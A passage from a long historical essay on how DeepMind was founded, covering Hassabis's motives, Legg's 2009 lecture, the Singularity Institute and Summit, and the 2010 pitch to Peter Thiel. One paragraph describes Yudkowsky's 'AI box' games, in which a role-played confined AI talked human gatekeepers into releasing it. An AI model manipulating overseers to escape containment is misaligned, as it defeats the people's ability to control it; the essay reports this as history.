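Repetition doesn't make the claim stronger, because every version comes from Hassabis. The most detailed is Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which its publisher, Penguin Random House (2026), advertises as having "unprecedented access" to him. The Critic's review noted that Hassabis had cooperated at length and that Mallaby "assures us" that AGI was his lifelong goal. The DeepMind researcher David Silver, who has known Hassabis since they were both 15, could provide independent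 support, but he described to Whipple how Hassabis used to come up from London and win the prize money at chess tournaments in Suffolk.

The two interviews differ in some small details. Hassabis told GameStar that he was 13 when he entered the competition that led to his job at Bullfrog, but Whipple places it after his A levels. Hassabis has not always made the story grander in retelling it. GameStar described him as the best chess player of his age in the world, but in 2018 he said he had been second to the Hungarian Judit Polgár.

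Hassabis can know that he wanted to build AI before 2009, but even with a perfect memory he could not know whether he would have started a company in 2010 if he had never met Legg.

### The books he names

Legg came to Kurzweil's ideas through books, so Hassabis's reading is another place to look for the movement's influence. In a 2018 tweet reproduced by Read This Twice, Hassabis named Iain M. Banks's *Consider Phlebas* (1987) as one of his favourite books and said he had read it while programming *Theme Park*. The game supports this, since its cheat code is "Horza", the name of the novel's main character. The novel is the first of Banks's books about the Culture, a society of great abundance where superintelligent machines called Minds live alongside people and mostly look after them. Hassabis therefore almost certainly knew the idea of superintelligence, in a hopeful fictional form, by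 1994, six years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. Reading the novel does not show that he already meant to build such a machine.

Mallaby gives most weight to another novel, Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), in which a small, gifted boy trains on a space station to save the human race. He writes in the opening of the biography, which the Swiss bookseller Ex Libris reprints, that the book "made sense of who he really was". But Hassabis discovered it partway through his doctorate, between 2005 and 2009, too late for it to have given him a plan in his teens, though it may have affected how he saw his role.

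Most Recommended Books quotes Hassabis on two non-fiction books, Steven Weinberg's *Dreams of a Final Theory*, about the search for the basic laws of physics, and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about minds, mathematics and self-reference. Neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky wrote any of these books, and the choice of Weinberg fits the motive Hassabis usually gives. He told the Nobel interviewer that he wanted AI as the ultimate tool for scientists. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis, during a conversation in a London park, described reality as "screaming" at him to understand it. Hassabis said that understanding it would bring him closer to what he would call God.

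Hassabis's reason for building AGI was different from Legg's. By 2009 Legg had forecast when AGI would arrive and seriously feared what would follow. Hassabis wanted to answer questions about nature. That would have been just as good a reason in 1995 or 2025, so it doesn't explain why he began in 2010.

### Legg's lecture of 2009

Mallaby told Ferriss that a talk Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In it, Legg explained why better algorithms, more data and faster computers would produce superintelligence by about 2030. According to Mallaby, the video shows Legg smiling as he then warns that the machines might do things people cannot control. An audience member protested that Legg had described a threat to humanity without offering a remedy. Legg replied, almost giggling, "How do we stop it?" Mallaby thinks Legg laughed because human extinction is too absurd to contemplate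 with a straight face.

This talk may be the "Halloween Scenario" talk that Legg gave at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. Both talks date from 2009, survive on video and end with a warning. But Mallaby gives the date of superintelligence as 2030, whereas Legg's last slide at Birkbeck was about the early 2020s. Legg may also have given similar talks elsewhere. Wood, who chaired the Birkbeck meeting, put the audience at 50 and did not mention Hassabis.

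Legg's final slide made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

1. Ordinary desktop computers will run at a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations per second.
2. Researchers will have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce deep belief networks.
3. Neuroscientists will understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

Legg concluded from these that many groups would be building AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results, and the owners of the largest supercomputers would let them use the machines, which by then would be a thousand times faster than a desktop. An almost human-level program could then become superintelligent quite suddenly. He expected that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make it safe by that time.

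The step from more computing power to a sudden jump in intelligence is the weak point. A reader commenting on Wood's report suggested that even getting close to human level might take 10,000 such supercomputers, because so much about how human intelligence works was still unknown.

This argument would have appealed to Hassabis. The third assumption concerned neuroscience, his own field, and Legg told the audience that the neuroscientists he had asked expected to meet it before 2020. Legg also described MC-AIXI, an approximation of Hutter's ideal agent that can run on a real computer. The same program had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of *Pac-Man* without any built-in strategy for them, which would have interested Hassabis because he had spent his youth playing games and writing AI for them. Above all, if many groups would soon be trying to build AGI, anyone who hoped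 to be first had to start soon.

Mallaby claims both that AGI was Hassabis's lifelong goal and that a lecture in 2009 caused the company. Both can be true if the lecture affected when Hassabis started the company and with whom, but not his aim. Hassabis told Whipple that after Elixir it "still didn't feel time" to start DeepMind, so by his own account he had not yet settled on a date. But he finished his doctorate in 2009, and his plan would have reached its last stage that year with or without Legg. The lecture may have led him to start the company a few years earlier, or it may not have changed the timing.

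If Mallaby meant the Birkbeck talk, the movement had a small part in it. The Lecture List (2009) names the UK Transhumanist Association as the organiser. A member signing as estropico (2009), in *ExtroBritannia*, advertised the talk on the Extropy mailing list, where transhumanists had been arguing about the Singularity for years. The Association gave Legg a room and an audience, but he hardly needed either to reach Hassabis, since both men held research posts at the Gatsby Unit.

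### A company, and Suleyman's part in it

Legg and Hassabis could both have stayed in universities. Legg had a research grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Hassabis had won a Sir Henry Wellcome Fellowship for 2009 and 2010, which he held jointly at University College London, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard.

Hassabis's explanation for choosing a company is mostly about money. He told the Nobel interviewer that new fields of research need many expensive computers, so scientists might as well use private funds. He also wanted to bring together specialists in machine learning, engineering, physics, biology and philosophy. His model was Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research centre, where the transistor was invented. He was answering a question about whether it mattered that Google DeepMind was a private company and not a university, so he was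 defending the arrangement in 2024 and may not have reasoned this way in 2010. Still, the explanation is consistent with his career, since he had already started one company and knew how to hire people and raise money.

The comparison with Bell Labs is imperfect because a telephone monopoly's profits funded that laboratory, and a start-up has no profits. Hassabis and Legg needed an investor who would pay for years of research with no product. But a company could say openly that it was building AGI, which many academics still thought too risky for their careers.

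Suleyman came from outside both AI and the Singularity movement. He grew up in north London, the son of a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse, and was a close friend of Hassabis's younger brother. After leaving Oxford, he helped found a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that helped opposing groups settle disputes. According to Mallaby, Hassabis proposed the idea of DeepMind to Suleyman over a game of poker.

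He had no technical training, but he brought experience of building organisations and dealing with institutions, a wish to see AI do something useful soon, and his own interest in who would control the technology. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, describes him as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to make Google agree to an ethics and safety board. That was years after the founding, but it suggests that some of the company's concern about AI's effects came from politics and social work and owed nothing to Yudkowsky.

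### What Hassabis got from the movement through Legg

*Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Legg was therefore probably his main connection with it until the summer of 2010.

Hassabis very likely picked up the term "AGI" this way. Legg had helped to invent it, and few people outside a small community used it. Hassabis was using it in public by August 2010, when he gave a talk at the Singularity Summit that DeepMind (2019) lists as *A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI*. He might well have had the idea long before he had the word. Almost nobody was using the term in March 2002, when he spoke to GameStar, so its absence from that interview doesn't show that he lacked the idea.

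Hassabis and Legg shared an interest in the talk's theme. Five months earlier, Legg had argued in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010) that neuroscience offered useful ideas for designing AGI. Legg had trained in mathematics and Hassabis in neuroscience, so Hassabis may have influenced Legg on this subject at least as much as Legg influenced him.

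Hassabis's concern with safety is harder to trace. It does not appear in his early interviews, and Legg had been arguing about safety in public since at least 2008, so Legg is the obvious source. But the two had different ideas about what to do. According to Mallaby, Hassabis shared the movement's assumption that the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", a single project with no rivals. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, modelled partly on Ender's space station and partly on the Manhattan Project. In his 2009 funding plan, Legg had called for several competing teams, so on this point Hassabis was closer to the Singularity Institute than Legg was. Hassabis may have got the idea from Card's novel and the history of physics, and Mallaby does not say that he held it before 2010.

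Legg's most practical contribution may have been knowing whom to ask for money. Ferriss read out a passage from the biography saying that the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an "eccentric financier". Gammon was open to the bet because he saw something deeply religious in AGI, which he called finding "God's algorithm". Hassabis could therefore find a sympathetic listener outside Thiel's circle, but he had not yet found a backer on the scale he needed. Legg had already won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute and followed the American one closely enough to dispute its plans, so he was well placed to know that one of its main donors was a venture capitalist.

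## What the Singularity Institute and its Summit spread, and to whom

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had spent ten years trying to reach people who might build superintelligence or pay for it. It started with mailing lists and long online essays, later added two blogs, and from 2006 held the Singularity Summit. Legg read and commented on one of the blogs. The Summit is the only firm evidence of direct contact with Hassabis.

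### Mailing lists and essays

Yudkowsky was writing about the Singularity before the Institute existed. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to November 1996, when he was 17. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. A second list, SL4, opened in February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", his label for ideas so strange that very few people could discuss them calmly.

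Yudkowsky also tried out his arguments about danger on the lists. In the "AI box" experiments, he played an AI confined to a computer that could only exchange typed messages with a human gatekeeper, and he tried to talk the gatekeeper into letting it out. The *Timeline* records three of these games between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI in all of them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people could not safely contain a superintelligence. The third gatekeeper was Carl Shulman, who four years later questioned Legg's forecast in the comments on his blog.

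The Institute published most of its essays on its own website, so they did not go through academic review. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), for example, proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Academic recognition came late. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009, in the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit, where Yudkowsky gave a talk on Friendly AI, so the Summit may have contributed to their decision to include it.

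Some of the Institute's technical work was close to Legg's. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists among the Institute's main publications a 2009 paper on "universal artificial intelligence", Hutter's name for the theory behind AIXI. Legg had finished his thesis on the same theory by then, so on this subject the Institute was following researchers like him.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He eventually wrote most of this material as posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky finished this long series of essays, known as the Sequences, in April 2009. Most of the essays were about how people reason and make mistakes, and AI was only one of their subjects.

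Legg's argument with Yudkowsky in September 2008 must have begun on Overcoming Bias, because LessWrong did not open until the following February. Later that autumn, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many projects to advance together by borrowing from one another. The Institute published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. If Yudkowsky was right, whoever built the first AGI would decide what happened to everybody, so an ambitious reader had a reason to want to build it first.

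Yudkowsky started LessWrong with his old posts from Overcoming Bias. The Institute called it a key place for recruiting, and by August 2011 claimed more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in London and over 20 other places. The visitor count overstates the audience for the argument about AI, because many readers came for advice on clear thinking. It also dates from a year after Hassabis and Legg went to San Francisco.

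### The Summit from 2006 to 2012

*Singularity Summit*, MIRI's own record of the conference, names the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the conference's founders. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and Center for the Study of Language and Information co-sponsored the first meeting with Kurzweil's website, and Thiel moderated it. After 2008 the Summit alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

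| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | Philosopher Nick Bostrom, author Douglas Hofstadter, environmentalist Bill McKibben |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Thiel, Norvig, roboticist Rodney Brooks, venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Vinge, Goertzel, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Thiel, Hutter, AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, philosopher David Chalmers |
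| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Hassabis, Legg, neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, professional sceptic James Randi |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Thiel, physicist Max Tegmark, economist Tyler Cowen |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Vinge, Norvig, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker |

The attendance figures are rough and do not show steady growth. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article, gives 1,300 for the first meeting. MIRI claims that the Summit regularly attracted over 800 people, and the 2011 plan gives about 1,000. An attendee's account, *THE SINGULARITY SUMMIT 2010 (day 1)* (2010), puts the 2010 audience at 600. The organisers had a reason to give high numbers, and one person's estimate is not very reliable either. The programme clearly grew, from twelve speakers on one day to about 25 over two days.

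By August 2011 the Summit was beginning to make a profit. In December 2012 the Institute sold it to Singularity University, a training organisation in Silicon Valley that Kurzweil had co-founded. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the Institute and suited the buyer better. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form.

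### Kurzweil's forecasts and Yudkowsky's warnings

The Summit programmes support Fox's view. Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits, but MIRI lists no talk by Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, in 2008 or 2012. Of the 21 sessions it lists for 2010, only one has a title that refers to making AI safe, *Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.*, by the robot designer David Hanson. Speakers could discuss danger under other titles, and that year the biotechnology executive Gregory Stock warned that human values would not survive in a world of minds that could be copied and backed up. But most of the programme was about the brain, longer life and new technology.

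Kurzweil had many more readers than Yudkowsky because he wrote popular books, which people could buy without having heard of the Institute. Legg read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before the Institute existed or soon after it began. At the 2010 Summit, Kurzweil predicted by video link that people would fully model and simulate the human brain within two decades. He said computers would by then be millions of times more powerful than a brain, and that people would not solve the great problems of civilisation until then. A listener who believed him had a strong reason to build AGI as soon as possible.

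Yudkowsky's argument that such a machine would probably kill everybody reached far fewer people, mostly through long essays. The Institute presented a milder version to the public. Its 2011 plan stated that superintelligent machines with "stable, beneficial goals" could bring unprecedented well-being, and described the Institute's work as ensuring they had such goals. People who discovered the Institute through the Summit would mostly have heard that AGI was coming and would be enormously important, and only sometimes that building it might be a mistake.

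Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the magazine 1843, reports that Thiel, the Summit's best-known backer, told the 2009 Summit his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Thiel thought the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. This view of the future is closer to Kurzweil's than to Yudkowsky's.

### Hassabis's talk, 14 August 2010

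Hassabis spoke on the first afternoon, at the Hyatt Regency. Two days earlier, he had explained over Skype what he planned to say, according to The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He argued that AI researchers had been studying intelligence at the wrong level of detail.

Hassabis rejected both the rule-based AI he had disliked at Cambridge and attempts to copy the brain's wiring, such as IBM's SyNAPSE project and the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. He compared copying the wiring to taking a computer apart and studying its transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. In the interview he said AGI was at least 50 years away by that method, so he disagreed sharply with Kurzweil, who spoke the same day.

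Hassabis proposed to look for the algorithms the brain uses to learn and remember, and to rewrite them for computers. The main gap he saw was between perception and concepts. Programs were getting better at recognising images and sounds, but they had no good way to get from there to an abstract idea, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He thought brain scans and recordings from single cells could show how the brain did it. He also told the audience that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them. DeepMind's programs later learned from games partly by replaying their own past experience, so the company followed the research plan described in the talk.

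The interview is also relevant to Hassabis's claim that he had long planned to build AGI. The interviewer wrote that Hassabis had moved from games to AGI in 2005 and taken his doctorate for that purpose. This account predates the profiles of him as a successful founder, but it traces the plan back only to 2005, not to his teens. He was also about to look for investors, so he already had a reason to present his career as preparation for AGI.

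Safety does not come up in the interview, in Hodson's account of the talk or in the attendee's notes on it. The talk may have mentioned it in passing, but a warning that AGI might destroy humanity would hardly be missing from all three. The attendee mainly remembered the technical vocabulary and the claim that scientists had published 50,000 neuroscience papers in 2008.

Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, but does not say who gave it to him. The source for the year of trying is unclear, because Hassabis declined to be interviewed for the article and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous. If the report is right, Hassabis began trying around the summer of 2009, about when he finished his doctorate. His opening slide showed a blue swirl and the name DeepMind, which Hodson describes as the company's first public appearance.

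### Legg's talk and his new test

Legg gave a talk on the second day titled *Universal measures of intelligence*. Nobody could calculate the measure in his thesis, so he described a practical substitute, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It measures a program's performance in a large sample of environments instead of all of them. Legg had used it to test MC-AIXI, the program he had described at Birkbeck, in more than 1,000 environments.

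*quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), written by an attendee, calls Legg's talk the most interesting of the Summit but points out a weakness. Legg did not say exactly which environments he had included, because that would take a 50-page paper, so the sample might have favoured the program he was testing. Legg defended the sample on the grounds that different parts of it gave roughly similar results, and that a person who tried a few of the environments found some easy, some very hard and some incomprehensible.

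The same attendee raised the safety concern that someone could use the AIQ as the scoring rule in genetic programming, a method that generates many programs, keeps the best, alters them at random and repeats. The attendee thought that, with enough computing power, this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans". Legg's test would make that easier because it would score general intelligence automatically. The attendee presented the concern as a personal one and did not attribute it to Legg.

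Legg knew about the danger, since he had ended his Birkbeck lecture with it. He may have left it out in San Francisco because he hoped to meet investors, or because he had new results to show, having done much of the work on the test the week before. He also joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby for a panel on narrow and general intelligence, where safety could easily have come up.

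It is easier to see why the Institute would have wanted Legg. Hutter, his former supervisor, had spoken at the 2009 Summit. In June 2010 the Institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, recommended Legg's work to a sceptical blogger, who wrote in *measuring a computer's iq the singularity way* (2010) that it contained "some real math". Legg may therefore have helped Hassabis get invited, though Hassabis had himself won prizes and published well-known research.

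### Why a founder would go there

An academic conference could also have given Hassabis and Legg an audience for AGI. Goertzel and Hutter were leading figures in a yearly AGI research conference that began in 2008. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applications of AI in July 2010, a month before the Summit, that he still expected the Singularity before 2030. Legg had lectured on the Singularity at the Gatsby Unit and on AGI at Oxford. So by 2010 scientists could discuss AGI with each other without going to the Summit.

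The Summit presented AGI to a wider audience, alongside talks by well-known scientists. Sejnowski, a leading neuroscientist from the Salk Institute, spoke right after Hassabis. But other sessions would have put off a cautious academic. Earlier that day Steve Mann, billed in the programme as the world's first cyborg, wore a camera over his eye and performed on an instrument played by touching jets of water.

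Investors were much harder to find at a research conference than at the Summit. The Singularity Institute described itself in 2011 as a "networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors". The Summit's 2007 programme included Jurvetson, Thiel, who spoke on financial markets, and the entrepreneur Barney Pell, whose talk covered how to fund AGI. In 2009 Thiel joined a panel called *Venture capitalism*. A founder looking for money could see from past programmes that investors went to the Summit and took AGI seriously enough to discuss it in public.

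Not everyone who attended the Summit agreed with the Institute. In June 2010 an author at GiveWell (2010), an organisation that recommends charities to donors, announced plans to attend that year's Summit. The author thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits but did not think the Institute was a good use of donors' money, and in 2012 GiveWell still declined to recommend it. A writer for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal sceptical of transhumanism, attended the New York Summit and dismissed one speaker's technical plan as "a hodgepodge".

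Hassabis's year of trying to get into the Summit also shows only that he valued the access, not that he shared the organisers' beliefs. By the time he spoke there in 2010, he had two partners, a research plan and a name for the company, so that Summit came too late to give him the idea for DeepMind. It could still have affected whether he found the money. Thiel did not speak that year, so Hassabis and Legg could not count on meeting him on stage, and they approached him at a party at his house.

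## Accounts of the August 2010 meeting with Peter Thiel

Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house in August 2010 and asked him for money the next day. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a detailed account in the New York Times, says that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. If so, the person best known for warning about AGI personally helped an AGI company find its first large investor. Mallaby gives more credit to Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner who, by Mallaby's account, talked the firm into the deal.

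### The party and the pitch

A longer reprint of the same article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), describes the party. Hassabis, then 34, walked into Thiel's living room and saw a chessboard. He told the Times he had been preparing for the meeting for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, and had decided the game would be his "unique hook".

Hassabis assumed that many of the guests would want money from Thiel, their host, and he later recalled having about a minute with him. So he aimed only to get a second meeting, and talked about the bishop and the knight in chess instead of describing his company. He said there was a deep tension between the two pieces because they had the same value but the best players understood how different their strengths were.

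Chess players usually count a bishop and a knight as worth about three pawns each. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move, but it moves only diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour. A knight makes short jumps, but it can pass over other pieces and eventually reach any square. Bishops tend to be stronger when the board is open, and knights when blocked pawns get in the way. Trading one for the other is therefore even by the usual count but may change the whole game.

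Most keen chess players know this, and Thiel had played as a junior. The remark probably worked more because it showed that Hassabis was a serious player who wasn't asking for anything than because it told Thiel something new.

Thiel invited the group back the next day. They found him in his kitchen, still sweating from a workout, and the three founders made their pitch. Soon afterwards he and his firm agreed to invest. The Times did not report what the founders said in the kitchen, so it is unclear whether they talked about the dangers of AGI or only about building it.

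The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* describes an evening reception on Marina Boulevard to mark the start of the 2010 Summit. The Times placed Thiel's house near the Palace of Fine Arts, which is close to that street, so this may have been the party where Hassabis met Thiel. If so, they met either the night before Hassabis's talk or a few hours after it. His place on the programme was what mattered, because speakers could expect an invitation, so he may not have needed Thiel to hear the talk.

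The year that Hassabis says he spent preparing also helps to date his plan. Hodson reported that he spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit, which was probably the same effort. If so, he had chosen Thiel as a target by about the summer of 2009. Hassabis tells the story well and may have rounded the figure, but even a few months of preparation would mean that he came to San Francisco intending to approach Thiel.

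### The accounts compared

Mallaby's biography also covers the introduction. According to *Book review*, a Substack review of the biography separate from the LessWrong one, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Thiel. In his interview with Ferriss, Mallaby did not mention Yudkowsky when describing how Founders Fund came to invest.

Hassabis gave his own short account of the meeting in a 2017 talk, which Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) quotes. Cade Metz, the first-named reporter on the Times article, also wrote *Genius Makers*, a book about the researchers whose ideas set off the competition between the big technology companies. The book and the article are therefore not independent evidence.

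| Account | Who made the introduction | Where | What was said | Who came to the follow-up | Who the source was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis in 2017, quoted by Business Insider | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Thiel decided at the first pitch but needed convincing about London | Not mentioned | Hassabis |
| New York Times, 2023: Metz and colleagues; longer text from ABS News Service | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis | Party at Thiel's house | The bishop and the knight | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, the next day | Hassabis for his preparation; nobody named for the introduction |
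| *Genius Makers*, by Metz | Account of the meeting not traced | – | – | – | Same journalist as the Times article |
| Mallaby's biography, summarised in the Substack *Book review* | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg | The Summit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length |
| Mallaby in 2026, answering Ferriss about Nosek | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Hassabis refused to move to California | Not mentioned | Mallaby, who had spoken to Hassabis and Thiel |

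Yudkowsky, Legg and Nosek have given no known first-hand account of the meeting. Thiel's remark to Mallaby about that time concerns Hassabis's character, not how they met.

The disagreement about the location probably doesn't matter, because the reviewer was summarising a long book in a few paragraphs and could easily have treated a party for the speakers as part of the Summit. It is harder to tell whether Suleyman was there. The Times says all three founders pitched in the kitchen, but the reviewer wrote that Hassabis and Legg went to America to find money and did not mention Suleyman going. Business Insider also names all three, but it was summarising the Times, so it is not independent evidence.

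### Whether Yudkowsky introduced them

Yudkowsky probably introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Both the Times and the Substack reviewer say so, and none of the other accounts contradicts them. But both may depend on Hassabis, who talked to the Times and to Mallaby. Mallaby could also have taken the detail from the Times article, which came out more than two years before his book.

The Times was also imprecise about Yudkowsky elsewhere. It credited him with creating the Summit, which Kurzweil and Thiel had co-founded. It wrote that all three DeepMind founders had a connection to him, but only Legg is known to have had one before that summer. The article's theme was that the people most afraid of AI had decided to build it, and Yudkowsky introducing AGI founders to an investor fits that theme well. The reporters therefore had a reason to make him prominent, though this doesn't suggest that they invented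 the introduction.

The Times wrote that one of Hassabis's two colleagues had met Yudkowsky years before, "and he snagged them speaking spots at the conference". The colleague must be Legg, but "he" could mean either Legg or Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky arranged the spots, he helped the founders twice, because he later took Hassabis to Thiel. If Legg arranged them, he used his own standing with the Institute.

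In either case, Yudkowsky's help depended on Legg. According to the reviewer, Hassabis did not know Yudkowsky until Legg introduced them that weekend. Yudkowsky was therefore vouching, at most, for the friend of someone he had argued with online. He did not necessarily approve of the company, and there is no account of him urging Thiel to invest.

The founders therefore had some help in reaching Thiel, but they did most of the work themselves. Hassabis had already picked Thiel out, learned what he liked and got himself onto the Summit's programme. Once he was in Thiel's living room with his opening ready, he could have approached Thiel on his own. Getting invited was the hard part, and for that he depended on the Summit, which Yudkowsky's Institute organised.

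### Thiel, Yudkowsky and the Singularity

It is unclear how Thiel and Yudkowsky first met. Thiel's recorded support for the Institute began in December 2005, ten months after it moved to the Bay Area. Forbes (2009) reported that he had given it more than $100,000 by the 2009 Summit.

Thiel has suggested that his involvement began earlier. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a post on the blog *New Savanna*, transcribes part of a talk he gave to the Oxford Union. In the talk, he said he had begun "getting involved in all these things" twenty years before, and he described the mood of about 2003. But he may have meant futuristic technology in general, since his first recorded support for the Institute came more than two years after that.

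In the same talk, Thiel said he had thought the Institute he was supporting was pushing "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", while telling people to be a little careful. He said people who talked about AI in those days were generally optimistic. They knew that a machine smarter than people might be dangerous and thought they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but they still wanted to build it.

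That is a fair description of the Institute in 2000, but a poor one of Yudkowsky after he changed his mind in 2002. Thiel may misremember the contrast with what came later as sharper than it was. Still, his account matches the impatience for the Singularity that Hodson says he expressed at the 2009 Summit. A donor who thought this way could fund both Yudkowsky and an AGI company without seeing a conflict.

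Thiel later turned against the Institute, telling the Oxford Union that by 2015 it seemed to have moved from transhumanism to something "Luddite". He saw confirmation of this in a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not work out how to make AI safe and should aim to die with more dignity.

So if the movement's beliefs influenced Thiel's decision in 2010, they were probably its beliefs about how soon AGI might come and how much it would matter. There is little evidence of a safety motive. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who became a major donor to AI safety, invested in DeepMind, but he noted in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he took no part in the first round.

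It is also uncertain how much of Thiel's interest in AGI came from the movement. He may have learned from the Institute to take AGI seriously, or he may have sought out the Institute because he already did. In either case, he had spent years among people who discussed AGI as a practical project, which very few venture capitalists had done. Hassabis therefore did not have to convince him that AGI was worth discussing, whereas most investors would have ended the conversation there.

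### Unpopular ideas and the rule against voting

Thiel's views on venture capital also gave him reasons to invest. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because doing so was contrarian. Mallaby told Ferriss that most people at the time would have thought the plan "nuts", since AI could not even recognise a cat in a photograph.

An investor can have a financial reason to like unpopular ideas. When many investors want to fund the same company, they bid up its share price, so even a success may not earn them much. A company pursuing an idea that others have rejected is cheaper to invest in, and its few backers own a large part of it if it succeeds. But most rejected ideas are bad, so a contrarian needs some way to choose among them. Thiel's years with the Institute may have given him a way to judge ideas about AGI.

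The LessWrong reviewer adds that by late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre, given how few people took AGI seriously in 2012. But that reason suggests Thiel was judging DeepMind as an investment rather than as a cause. If he had mainly wanted to see AGI built, he would have welcomed other people's interest. The price alone might explain his decision, though, and the report of his reasons is second-hand.

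Founders Fund was organised to make investments that most people would refuse. In a passage of the biography that Ferriss read out, Mallaby explains that partners in most venture firms vote on each investment, so a company that several of them dislike gets no money. Thiel thought voting would leave his firm with middling companies that nobody had objected to. Since nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few unlikely successes, he wanted to avoid collective decisions and let each partner back the companies he believed in.

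For example, suppose a firm divides $10 million equally among ten companies. If it chooses ten that every partner finds sensible, and each returns $2 million, it gets back $20 million. If it chooses ten that most partners think hopeless, each with a one in ten chance of returning $100 million and otherwise nothing, it gets back $100 million on average, but partners who decided by vote would always choose the sensible companies.

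The argument depends on the enthusiasts being right about the odds. If the real chance of success is one in a hundred, the ten long shots return $10 million on average, which is only the money the firm put in. Even if the chance is one in ten, there is about a 35% chance that all ten companies fail. Ferriss asked how the firm dealt with this risk. Mallaby said the partners argued a good deal about DeepMind as the sums grew, but he did not describe a formal safeguard.

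The rule made it easier for DeepMind to get its first investment, because a partner who thought AGI was a fantasy could not simply vote the company down. The founders needed only one or two people at the firm who were willing to commit themselves.

### Nosek and the objection to London

Nosek was the most committed of them. Mallaby described him to Ferriss as a puppyish enthusiast who could not be held back once he fell in love with an idea and its founder. He had shown this with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, pressing Founders Fund to invest more and more money. By 2010 he was making a few risky bets on new technology in the hope of finding the next Musk, and he then met Hassabis.

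Nosek had to overcome his partners' objection to a company based in London. Hassabis would not move to California, and Mallaby, who included Thiel among the doubters, joked that to the Founders Fund partners London might as well have been Somalia. Nosek insisted that they had to do the deal and offered to fly to London for the board meetings himself. The offer mattered because Thiel doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of a partner's time. He thought a venture capitalist should choose companies well and then let them succeed or fail on their own.

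Business Insider quotes Hassabis as saying in a 2017 talk that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", which seems to suggest a smaller role for Nosek. Hassabis also said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast, because he thought nobody could build a successful big technology company anywhere but Silicon Valley. The founders "eventually" convinced him that there were good reasons to be in London, so some of the persuasion may have come after that meeting.

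These statements are consistent if Thiel liked the company at once but agreed to its location only later. Hassabis must have meant the meeting in the kitchen, because he was describing his first pitch and had deliberately not pitched at the party. Thiel's quick decision would then have left the question of London open, and Nosek could have helped to settle it. Hassabis credited "we", which may or may not include Nosek.

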